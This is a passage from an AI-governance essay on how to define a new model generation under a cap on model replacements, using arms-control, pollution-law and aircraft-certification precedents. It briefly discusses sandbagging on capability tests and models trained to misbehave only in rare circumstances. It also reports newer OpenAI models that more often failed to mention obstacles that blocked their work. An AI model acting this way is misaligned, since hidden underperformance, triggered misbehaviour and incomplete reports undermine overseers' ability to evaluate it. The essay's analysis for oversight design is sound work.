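For add-on weights, a strict total would instead count too much. Suppose 10,000 customers each tune an add-on for the same model, using 0.01% of its pretraining compute. Together they use as much compute as pretraining did, but no customer's model differs much from the reviewed one. It makes more sense to keep a separate total for each add-on and combine totals only if the developer merges several add-ons or trains another model on their outputs.

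Learning that happens outside the weights is harder to deal with. A developer could freeze its model and have it write down what it learns. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives the example of a model that can read a million tokens at once, with half of that space set aside for the current task. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then the company may have a new model, which takes over the notes and condenses them. The hash of the weights would not change between releases, no training compute would accumulate, and the knowledge would pass to the new model at each counted event.

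For now, notes are a weaker tool than training. They supply facts and methods, but the essay predicts that real gains in intelligence will come only with the next model. Notes are easier to supervise, though, because people can read and delete them, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove one bad lesson from a network's weights. A cap that shifted some learning from weights into notes might therefore help reviewers. That advantage could fade if developers train models to write notes for other models, because such training may, according to the essay, produce dense text that people struggle to read.

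Examiners can deal with notes by testing the whole system, including the weights, any add-ons and the memory, against the system they last reviewed. The important notes are those that a company's own AI researchers share. Examiners could copy these at each review and compare them with the previous copy. They would not need to read every customer's private notes.

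## How missile treaties, air pollution law and aircraft certification defined a new type

Arms negotiators, environmental regulators and aviation authorities have all had to define when a changed product becomes a new one, just as medical regulators have. Governments and companies with a lot at stake then argued that something new was only a modified version of something old. Developers under a succession cap would have the same incentive.

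### SALT I counted launchers

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union produced their first agreements, known as SALT I, in 1972. According to the text reprinted by the National Academies, neither side could start building more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after July 1 of that year. Launchers were sensible to count because satellites could photograph missile silos.

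The agreement did not limit warheads, and both countries were fitting their missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the US had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 submarine-launched missiles in 1967 and had not added any since. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* gives the same numbers of launchers for November 1978. But by then 550 of the land-based launchers and 496 of the submarine launchers were for missiles with multiple warheads.

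The land-based missile in question, Minuteman III, carried no more than three. If all 550 carried three and every other ICBM carried one, the same 1,054 launchers held

550 × 3 + 504 = 2,154

warheads, about twice as many as with one each. The US had deployed the first of these missiles in 1970, before the agreement, but a limit on launchers did nothing to stop it from deploying the rest.

SALT II added the limits on warheads that SALT I lacked. Neither side could put more warheads on an existing type of ICBM than it had already tested on that type by May 1, 1979. A cap on pretraining runs has the same weakness as SALT I because it leaves post-training unlimited, so it would also need a limit on how much post-training a developer may do on each base model.

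SALT I also prohibited converting launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones, but the two sides never agreed on what counted as heavy. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, which was much larger than the light missile it replaced. *Pentagon Official Warns of Soviet Defense Advantage* reports the Pentagon official Richard Perle's later complaint that the US had resolved this violation by accepting the SS-19 as light. SALT II finally defined a heavy ICBM as one heavier than the heaviest light ICBM already deployed, which was the SS-19, so the disputed missile counted as light. Similarly, if nobody defines a phrase like "substantially modified" in California's SB 53 until companies have built models that depend on the answer, the definition could be written to fit those models.

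### The five percent rule in SALT II

President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. The US Senate never ratified it, but both governments said they would observe its limits. It came close to limiting how often missiles could be replaced, since each side could test and deploy only one new type of light ICBM during the treaty's term. According to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), the US first proposed banning all new types, the Soviets refused, and the two sides compromised by letting each build one missile it was already planning.

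The treaty defined a new type by comparing it with every ICBM tested before May 1, 1979. A missile was new if it had a different number of stages or used a different type of propellant (liquid or solid) in any stage. It was also new if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5%. Throw-weight is the weight of the warheads plus the devices that release and aim them and any decoys. One such difference was enough, so a country could not offset a greater throw-weight by keeping the missile the same length.

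The negotiators also had to stop the one permitted new type from gradually turning into another. They allowed its dimensions to vary during early tests, then fixed a second baseline at the 25th launch, or at the last launch before deployment if that came sooner. From then on, the missile's length, diameter and weights had to stay within 5% of their values at that launch. Each side had to notify the other of the first launch and the launch that fixed the second baseline.

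This is a good template for a cap based on measured capability. A developer could experiment freely until a set point. Reviewers would then compare every later version with the one they had examined. SALT II also exempted harmless changes. A missile could become more than 5% lighter without counting as new if it did so by carrying fewer warheads or decoys.

### Whether the SS-25 was new

In 1982 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-24, a missile with multiple warheads, and told the US that this was its one new type. A few months later it began testing a smaller missile with a single warhead, which the US called the SS-25. The Soviets said the SS-25 was a permitted modernisation of the SS-13, a missile from the 1960s.

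The claim had some basis, since a US government summary published by the State Department's Office of the Historian describes the SS-25 as a small solid-fuel missile with one warhead and lists the SS-13 among earlier solid-fuel missiles of similar size. The dispute was mainly about throw-weight, and both US estimates of the increase were far above the limit. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency put the SS-25's throw-weight at 50% more than the SS-13's. Another press report, *Soviets Don't Honor SALT, but U.S. Will*, says the US government believed the SS-13 carried only half as much as the SS-25, which would make the increase 100%.

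Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the Soviet general staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one. The errors need not have been enormous for him to be right. If the US had estimated the two throw-weights at 100 and 150 units when the true values were 120 and 125, the true increase would have been 5/120, or about 4.2%, and the SS-25 would have passed on this measure.

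The two governments had no agreed figures to settle the matter. The data they exchanged with SALT II listed how many launchers and bombers each had, but not the size or weight of any missile. The Soviets would not disclose their missiles' specifications, so US analysts had to work from observations of test flights and from telemetry, the data that a missile radios to the ground during a test.

The Soviets encrypted much of that telemetry, most extensively on the SS-25, according to the Washington Post. SALT II prohibited encryption only when it impeded verification, and US officials conceded that deciding when it did was a judgment call. The Soviets insisted that their encryption was permitted. President Reagan wrote in *National Security Decision Directive 260* that almost total encryption had impeded US efforts to verify key provisions.

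In the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), Reagan found that the SS-25 was a prohibited second new type. The directive added that even if the missile was an existing type, as the Soviets claimed, it broke another rule on the US figures. On an existing type with a single warhead and a device for aiming it, the warhead had to make up at least half of the throw-weight. Without that rule, a country could test a powerful missile with one small warhead and keep room for more.

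No neutral body could decide between the two accounts. SALT II sent disputes to a joint commission where the two governments could discuss them, but the commission had no power to rule. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the US would stop observing SALT II, giving Soviet noncompliance as the main reason. By June the US counted 72 deployed SS-25s.

The 5% threshold failed because the two sides lacked a shared baseline and a way to resolve disagreements, not because 5% was the wrong number. Their successor treaty, START, signed in 1991, dealt with much of this. The two governments exchanged technical data on their missiles and agreed to broadcast telemetry from flight tests, generally without encryption. A 5% change in throw-weight was also no longer enough to make a missile new. The increase had to be at least 21%, and the length of the first stage, which is easier to check, had to change by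 at least 5%.

START's *Throw-Weight Protocol* also prevented a country from lowering the official throw-weight of a new type of ICBM by testing it only with light payloads. The greatest throw-weight shown in tests had to be at least the maximum the missile was calculated to be able to deliver over 11,000 kilometres. A cap based on capability scores needs an equivalent rule, so that a developer can't keep a new model from being counted by testing it with weak tools or too little computing time.

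### When an old power plant becomes a new one

The US Clean Air Act sets strict pollution standards for new industrial plants. An existing plant is generally exempt from those standards until its owner modifies it. A Justice Department brief to the Supreme Court described a two-step test for whether a project counts as a modification. The regulator first asks whether the project is a physical or operational change, and then whether that change increases emissions or produces a new pollutant.

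A plant owner whose project counts as a modification must get a permit before starting work and usually has to install modern pollution controls, so the owner has a strong reason to call the work maintenance. A cap on pretraining runs would similarly give developers a reason to extend old base models.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which administers the Act, has long exempted routine maintenance, repair and replacement. For years it decided each case by weighing the work's nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost. This flexibility let it refuse the exemption when an owner called a major rebuild a repair. In 1990, for example, a federal appeals court agreed with the EPA that replacing major components to extend the life of an old Wisconsin power plant was not routine. But owners could not always predict the EPA's decision before they spent the money.

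In October 2003 the EPA adopted a rule under which replacing a component with an identical or equivalent one would count as routine if it cost no more than 20% of the cost of replacing the whole process unit, such as a boiler and its generator. The work also could not change the unit's basic design or push it over any existing emission limit. If a new unit would cost $500 million, each replacement could cost up to $100 million. These conditions did not require owners to add up the costs of successive replacements, so five of them could in principle renew the whole unit. A developer might similarly split a large training update into small ones.

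New York and other states sued, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the rule down in *State of New York v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The Act defines a modification as "any physical change" that increases emissions. The judges held that "any" covered every ordinary kind of physical change, including equipment replacement. They said Congress had limited the definition only by requiring an increase in emissions, so the EPA could not add a limit based on cost.

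The court objected that the rule would let a plant below its emission limits pollute significantly more without any review, because the cost of a component does not show how much pollution will follow. It did not hold that a 20% threshold is unworkable, and Congress could have written one into the law. A compute threshold for AI updates is open to the same objection, so a legislature that wants one should write it into the statute. If the statute instead covers "any change that increases capability", an agency that exempts small training runs may lose in court.

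The EPA also argued that replacing old equipment could make plants more efficient and lower pollution overall, even if emissions rose at one plant. The D.C. Circuit had already rejected a similar argument for pollution-control projects, partly because Congress could reasonably have thought that trade-offs between pollutants are hard to measure. AI developers would make the same case for an update that reduced deception but improved hacking skills. If the cap applies to each ability or behaviour separately, regulators don't have to decide whether such a trade is worthwhile.

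Truly minor repairs can still be exempt under this strict reading. The judges acknowledged that agencies may overlook trivial increases, although they gave no opinion on how the EPA had applied that principle. A succession cap should explicitly exempt small fixes and define them by their effect, so that the exemption doesn't depend on an agency's discretion.

### Hourly or yearly emissions

Even a rule based on emissions needs a unit of measurement. Duke Energy, a power company, carried out 29 projects on its coal-fired units between 1988 and 2000, mostly replacing or redesigning boiler tubes. The work extended the units' lives and let them run for more hours. The government sued in 2000, arguing that Duke should have obtained permits because the projects would raise yearly emissions. Duke replied that a project was a modification only if it raised hourly emissions.

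Suppose a unit emits one tonne of a pollutant an hour and runs for 5,000 hours a year. After a repair, it still emits one tonne an hour but can run for 7,000 hours, so its yearly emissions can rise by 40%, from 5,000 tonnes to 7,000.

Two programmes under the Clean Air Act used the same statutory definition of a modification. The EPA's regulations for the first measured increases in emissions by the hour, and a federal appeals court ruled that its regulations for the second had to do the same. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that ruling in *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy* (2007). It held that the EPA could define an increase differently for programmes with different purposes, and that the second programme's regulations could not be read as requiring a rise in hourly emissions.

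Like hourly emissions, capability test scores do not measure total output. They measure how well a model does a task, but not how many tasks a company can afford to give it. If an update halves the cost of running a model without changing its scores, a company could run 20,000 copies for the price of 10,000 and might get twice as much AI research done. Leaving this out is acceptable if the cap exists to make people examine new abilities, because a cheaper copy has the same abilities. But if the cap is meant to slow AI-driven research, the total amount of work matters too, and drafters would need to measure it separately. If a definition refers only to an "increase in capability", whoever interprets it first will decide whether total work counts.

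### The Boeing 737 MAX

An aircraft maker needs a type certificate, which is official approval of a design, before it can sell a new kind of airliner. For later versions, it can usually apply to amend the existing certificate. Under US regulations, a changed aircraft needs a new certificate if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds the change so extensive that it requires a substantially complete investigation of whether the aircraft meets the rules. A succession cap should use a very similar test, based on whether the last review still describes the model. But the regulation sets no numerical threshold, so the FAA has to use its judgment.

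Another regulation, the changed product rule, determines which safety standards an amended design must meet. The default is the current standards, but a maker can use older ones for parts that the change doesn't affect, for changes that are not significant, and where meeting the current standards would be impractical or add little safety. To decide whether a change is significant, the FAA must consider it together with earlier relevant design changes. Some changes are automatically significant, including any that invalidate the assumptions behind the original certification.

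The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967. Boeing applied to add the 737 MAX to that certificate in 2012, and the FAA approved the MAX 8 in March 2017. The rule instructed the FAA to consider earlier changes, but in almost 50 years the FAA had not required a new certificate for the 737, despite several generations of engines, wings and electronics. The FAA also let Boeing keep an older design for alerting the crew to faults, which did not fully meet the current standard.

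The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward and higher, which changed how it handled at steep angles. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, based on readings from a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings activated it before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft.

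Official investigators found that the FAA had not fully understood what Boeing had changed. The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, published in September 2020, described notes from a 2013 Boeing meeting at which staff warned that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more work on certification and pilot training. They proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. The committee also concluded that the FAA had delegated too much of its work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf.

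Boeing first designed MCAS to move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised this limit to about 2.5 degrees during development. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the increase. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers said they did not.

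In October 2019, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function in the certification documents Boeing submitted. The panel recommended revising the rules so that regulators assess how each change affects the whole aircraft, instead of concentrating on the changed parts.

A special committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that requiring a new certificate for the Boeing 737 MAX would not necessarily have brought more rigorous scrutiny or a safer aircraft. That is plausible, because requiring one would not by itself have ensured that FAA engineers learned about the stronger version of MCAS. Similarly, calling an AI model new would not help much if the developer wrote the description of its changes and decided which of them reviewers should see.

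The Boeing 737 MAX case is most relevant to rules that treat all descendants of a base model as one generation, and to release laws that let developers decide whether a modification is substantial. The flight-control software MCAS was a small part of the aircraft, and OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users to be subtle. Under a limit on replacements, an independent examiner should compare the whole system with the last reviewed version before accepting a developer's claim that only a minor part has changed.

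### Where models differ from missiles and aircraft

Missiles and aircraft have dimensions that outsiders can measure. A satellite can photograph a silo, radar can track a test flight, and anyone with access to an airport can measure a plane. Throw-weight was the hardest quantity in SALT II to measure from outside, and it caused the biggest dispute. Nearly every relevant quantity of an unreleased AI model is similarly hard for outsiders to measure, because the weights are on the developer's computers. The number of weights is also a poor guide to what the model can do.

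The US had no Soviet SS-13 missile to weigh, but an AI examiner can run a saved copy of the last reviewed model beside its successor. The two sides can then argue about what a difference means without having to guess what the old model could do.

Missiles and aircraft also don't learn while in use. An airliner wears out, but its design stays the same until someone changes it. SALT II could use a missile's dimensions at the 25th launch as the baseline because they would not drift afterwards. A model that keeps training on its users' feedback has no final design, so its baseline has to be a snapshot from a specific date.

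The older disputes lasted much longer than an AI generation does. The government's case against Duke took 15 years and ended in a settlement in 2015. The SS-25 went from its first test to deployment while diplomats argued about it, and Reagan said in a June 1985 statement that some violations of this kind were by nature irreversible (Reagan Library, 1985). By contrast, the D.C. Circuit suspended the EPA's 20% rule in December 2003, so plant owners could not use it during the 27 months before the judges decided. A succession cap should likewise keep a disputed model out of AI research until someone independent has ruled on whether it counts as new.

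## Combined triggers and reviews on a fixed calendar

A rule can list several events and count whichever comes first, so that a change that doesn't meet one criterion may still meet another. AI companies have used rules of this kind to decide when to repeat their safety tests. Mistakes mattered less there, because an unnecessary test takes up staff time, while an unnecessary count under a succession cap could prevent the developer from releasing a model.

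### Company rules that paired compute with time

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, in September 2023. In the first version, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities both every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, according to the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic also promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next danger level.

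In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the three months to six. Its staff had found that testing every three months made them favour frequent tests over thorough ones. The six-month rule was still there in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. It was if either of two conditions held:

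- The model had gained at least fourfold in effective compute on automated tests in risky subjects.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements, such as better prompts and software tools, had accumulated.

If neither held, no further testing was necessary, although the official in charge of the policy could still order it.

A fourfold gain in effective compute meant that the model had improved as much as if Anthropic had trained the earlier model with four times the compute. Staff worked this out from test results, so the condition was closer to a capability test than to a record of chip use. The second condition used calendar time because Anthropic had no way to measure how much fine-tuning and better tools had added.

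Which condition comes first depends on the speed of progress. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, a K-fold gain takes

t = 12 × ln K / ln g

months. In a later version of the policy, Anthropic gives the example of a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so that g = 9. A fourfold gain then takes 7.6 months, and the six-month condition comes first. At double that pace, with g = 81, a fourfold gain takes 3.8 months and comes first instead. The calendar thus guarantees a minimum number of tests when progress is slow, and the compute condition adds more when progress speeds up. The two conditions coincide at 16-fold growth a year.

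In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Effective compute would have to grow about 1,300-fold a year before a sixfold gain took less than three months, so a model in continuous fine-tuning would nearly always reach the three-month trigger first. *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* objected that this was an aim and not a commitment. The company has revised the framework three times since, most recently in April 2026, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* concludes that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment.

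### Reports on fixed dates

Anthropic replaced its paired triggers in February 2026. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which it still listed as current on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has a new model. Each report covers every model that was public on a chosen date within the 30 days before publication. It also covers any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research, or that could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) discusses a model called Mythos 5 and another identified only as "Model 2".

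Fixed dates remove most of the incentive to argue about what is new. A developer can't postpone a report by keeping an old name or splitting an update. But it can produce any number of models between reports, and some will go unreported for months. If a report published on January 31 describes the models in use on January 1, a model that enters use on January 2 may not appear in a report until the end of July. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that the best models can complete would nearly quadruple in those seven months.

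Anthropic fills part of this gap with extra reports. It will publish an analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Anthropic decides whether either condition holds, so these reports bring back the problem of defining a new model. The policy also compares the current pace of AI progress with the fastest pace over at least three "model generations", a term it doesn't define.

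Reports on a fixed calendar would work better as a supplement to a succession cap than as a replacement for one. They guarantee that somebody looks at the developer's models regularly, but they don't make the developer wait for the result.

### Trigger points in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It combines light, frequent tests with occasional full assessments.

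Measure 1.2 requires companies to run the light tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. Each company chooses and justifies its own trigger points, which may depend on time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, how much compute the model uses to answer, or which tools it can use. The company must also do a full assessment before putting the model on the market, and another whenever certain conditions in Measure 7.6 are met.

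In the Model Report, a company explains to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires the company to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. Examples include further post-training, new tools, more compute per answer, a serious incident, and better test methods that cast doubt on the old results. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed version on the market.

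This test comes close to what reviewers under a succession cap need, since it depends on whether the last assessment still holds. It covers changes to a model's behaviour and tools as well as its skills. But "materially" has no numerical threshold, so under a cap it would be as open to dispute as California's "substantially modified". The test is also weaker for changes that stay inside the company, which require an update only within a reasonable time.

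The code also requires a company to update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing has changed or a more capable model will follow within a month. OpenAI copied the second exception into its own framework.

Samwald and colleagues use "model" to cover many versions when a company assesses risk, but only one version when it compares models. A cap could likewise count many versions as one generation while basing every comparison on a particular set of weights. Companies must also describe how they plan to develop a model over the next six months, including their use of other AI models. Reviewers under a cap could use the same information to plan their work.

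None of this limits how often a company may replace a model. A company that made ten major updates in a year and completed ten assessments would comply.

### Limits that need no count

Other proposals avoid counting models by regulating the developer, its computing power or the risk it creates.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that rules about models become less effective as more progress comes from outside the base model, through longer reasoning, better software or access to special data. They cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens. Gains like this can't be detected by counting new weights. One of their remedies is to oversee the organisation, including its reporting channels, safety committees and internal reviews. For example, a company might have to conduct an extra review before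 letting a model reason for much longer than usual.

Oversight of the developer can therefore cover improvements that a succession cap would miss. But it does little to create time for review, because a company with excellent procedures could still replace its model every week. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that such oversight can become box-ticking and that licensing may favour established companies, and they recommend combining oversight with other rules. They also discuss the objection that the base model still limits what better software can achieve. Many of the most impressive demonstrations used frontier models, which is a reason to keep watching new base models too.

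The AI Futures Project would limit the computing power available for research. In its example, a company must use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would check how the chips were used, and nobody would have to decide whether a model was new.

The group would ban purchases of AI-generated data and stop a company from training on records of customers' use. Under the publication rule, a company might keep its best methods out of its safety research to avoid revealing them, which would make that research less relevant. The group therefore suggests starting with a safety share of about 5% and raising it once the arrangement works.

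The shares slow research continuously instead of creating a pause between models, so reviewers may never get six weeks with a finished version. The shares also grow with a developer's total compute. If that total rises tenfold, 5% of it equals half of the original total.

The group's preferred long-term system limits risk directly. Several outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work causes an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1% a month. This targets risk more precisely than a succession cap does, but the estimates would be subjective and companies would press the assessors to lower them. Even the example maximum is alarming, because three companies at that limit for a year would create a combined risk of about 30% if their risks were independent.

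Absolute ceilings on training compute are simpler. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) mentions one such plan, Plan S, as a possible basis for an international deal. Plan S sets a separate limit on post-training. Without it, a developer could keep improving an existing base model. Inspectors would check the size of each training job and could ignore model names and generations. But a developer could train as many models as it liked below the ceiling, and better algorithms would make each one stronger. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the same ceiling would allow 27 times as much effective compute after three years.

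Amodei is open to limits on research compute but prefers to block the training and deployment of new models until suitable protections exist, because that gives developers a reason to build safer technology, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic has tried a version of this itself, delaying its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, according to a passage of Amodei's essay quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Under a succession cap, the required gap between models would end on schedule even if nobody had used it well. A conditional pause avoids that, but whoever judges the safeguards decides how short it can be.

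### An illustrative combined definition

The definition below is an illustration, and its numbers come from the examples in earlier sections. Counting from the last reviewed model, a generation ends at the first of these events:

1. The developer finishes a new pretraining run, or someone uses a checkpoint from it for anything except testing.
2. All training on the reviewed model and its descendants adds up to one third of the base model's training compute.
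3. A version scores seven points higher on an agreed capability index, or improves by a set amount on a separate test of AI research.
4. A version behaves worse than the reviewed model, by more than a set margin, on any behaviour in an agreed group of tests.
5. Six months have passed since reviewers took their snapshot, and the weights have changed during that time.

Whichever event comes first uses one unit of the allowance. Reviewers then take a new snapshot, and all five measurements restart from it. If only the triggering measurement restarted, a single update that used 35% of the base compute and gained eight points could use two units.

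Each condition can end a generation when another would take longer to do so. In the earlier example of daily updates, the compute total ends the generation on day 167. At the slower rate estimated for Cursor's model, the compute total wouldn't end it until day 417, so the calendar ends it first, after six months.

Combining triggers increases the number of models counted as new, including some counted by mistake. At the 5% false-alarm rate used earlier, 20 behavioural comparisons in a year would have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Requiring a second, independent test to confirm the first would cut that chance to about 5%, but it would also miss more real changes. If each test detects a harmful change 80% of the time, both will detect it only 64% of the time.

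Drafters could soften the fourth and fifth conditions by having them trigger a review without using a unit. A developer that had made only small repairs for six months would then lose no units. As with early reviews, the compute and capability totals would have to keep accumulating.

A combined definition still needs a separate limit on the size of a single jump, because a huge jump counts once against the replacement limit, just as a small one does.

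### OpenAI's models from August 2025 to November 2026

The table uses OpenAI's recent models to show how much of this an outsider could apply today. It lists GPT-5 and seven later models but leaves out several smaller releases.

| Model | Date | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Scores 150 on Epoch's index |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Has its own safety report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | In use by July 2026 | Scored 162 |
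| Research prototype | Disclosed July 2026, never released | More capable than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | Scored 166, later revised to 169 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 22, 2026 | Launched under a new name |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 29, 2026 | Followed GPT-6 Sol by a week |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Scores about 174 |

The score for GPT-6.2 Astra is approximate because in November Epoch reported only that the model roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2. The next table shows the result of applying each definition to the seven models that followed GPT-5, assuming GPT-5 was the last model reviewed.

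| Counted event | What the public record establishes | Not publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| New pretraining run | No definite count | Which models share a base |
| One third of base compute | No definite count | Compute used for each update |
| Seven-point gain | At least two events | The prototype's score |
| Public release | Six events | Nothing essential |
| First use for AI research | No definite count | When each model started |
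| Worse behaviour | No definite count | Results on one fixed set of tests |
| Six months of changing weights | At least two events | Exact dates of changes |
| Combined definition | At least two events | Whether the true number is as high as seven |

The seven-point rule counts at least two events because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12 points above GPT-5, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 12 above GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if Epoch has since raised Sol's score by three points, as it did for GPT-6 Astra, the second gap would still be about nine. It's less clear which model should have triggered each event. GPT-6 Astra was only four points above GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparison that tested both.

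The calendar also gives at least two, because the period lasted about 15 months and OpenAI kept releasing changed models. This count doesn't require access to the company's records, which is the main practical advantage of including a time limit.

OpenAI's results suggest that the behavioural condition would be hard to apply. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the company reported that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. An average across the tests might hide this change, while a rule based on the worst change in any one behaviour might count it, depending on the margin and on whether the agreed group included those two tests.

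A range of two to seven events in 15 months is too wide to enforce a cap of four a year. Regulators would need training records, deployment logs and access to OpenAI's saved models to narrow it.

### Evasions that the combination would catch

Many of the evasions described in earlier sections rely on a definition that uses only one criterion. A developer gains nothing by keeping an old name, calling a release a preview or holding a model back from the public, because none of the five conditions depends on a name or a launch.

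The compute total catches most disguised pretraining. In the scheme that began with a modest run of 10²⁴ operations, the next stage used 10²⁵, about 30 times the one-third threshold, so it would count even if the developer called it continued pretraining. The same total covers enlarged networks, endless runs, parallel copies and updates split into small pieces, provided it includes every descendant of the reviewed model.

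Distillation escapes unless the total also includes the private teacher's training and the developer's own synthetic data, which the EU's accounting partly leaves out.

Efficient training methods, direct edits to weights, longer reasoning and better software can all improve a model without much training compute. The capability condition should catch these improvements if examiners test the complete system as the company's researchers use it. The separate test of AI research would help catch a specialist model that gains little on a general index.

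A developer might deliberately make a new model perform badly in the capability tests. The AI Futures Project suggests that examiners fine-tune the model on AI research tasks to bring out hidden ability, and that AI auditors check the company's research for training meant to produce poor scores. If both safeguards fail, a review still takes place within six months under the fixed calendar. The same deadline applies if a developer trains the old model on the benchmarks to raise the baseline.

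The fifth condition does not account for written notes. A company could freeze a model's weights and let the model accumulate research notes for years, and the six-month period would never apply. The condition should therefore cover changes to add-on weights and to notes that the company's AI researchers share.

The combination is weakest against harmful behaviour that a small update introduces and the tests don't elicit. A model trained to behave well except in rare circumstances could pass the comparison, and a calendar review would help only if reviewers looked beyond the standard tests. None of the five conditions would catch training that a developer conceals completely, or work that it buys from a supplier. Closing these gaps would require data centre inspections and a ban on using outside code or data to avoid the cap.

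### Who decides whether a model is new

In the simplest arrangement, the developer itself declares each new generation. Anthropic's policy works much like this, since its chief executive and the official responsible for the policy make the final decisions about risk assessments. Self-declaration is fast and keeps secrets inside the company, but it lets the developer decide every doubtful case even though it benefits from counting fewer generations.

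A presumption would reverse this by counting every version with changed weights as new unless the developer showed that none of the five conditions applied. Similarly, under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company would act as though a model had crossed a danger threshold if staff couldn't show that it was far enough below. The presumption would give developers a reason to keep good records, because missing evidence would count against them.

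The burden would be heavy for a company like Cursor that updates its model every few hours. If a plan were approved in advance, the company would have to justify only the updates that came close to the plan's limits.

A government agency could make the decision instead. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) describes a US executive order that directs federal agencies to create a classified benchmarking process and use it to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners. A secret test is hard to train for, but a developer subject to a cap needs to know before an expensive training run whether the resulting model is likely to count, and secrecy would make that harder. Johnson reports that Amodei has suggested Congress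 let a federal AI centre determine when a pause is warranted.

Outside assessors work inside two leading AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. By the end of November, SecureBio and Accenture also had evaluators inside Anthropic. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These groups publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

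Such assessors could inspect the deployment logs and saved weights that the combined definition depends on. But the announced arrangements cover access and publication, and a succession cap would also require someone with the power to rule that a model is new. The companies also chose the assessors. Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports offer some protection, since they exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company and require approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board. For binding decisions, it would be safer for a regulator to appoint the assessors and pay them from a levy on all developers.

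Using several assessors would reduce mistakes. If each of three is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. In practice their errors would overlap because all three would rely on the same training records, kept by the developer.
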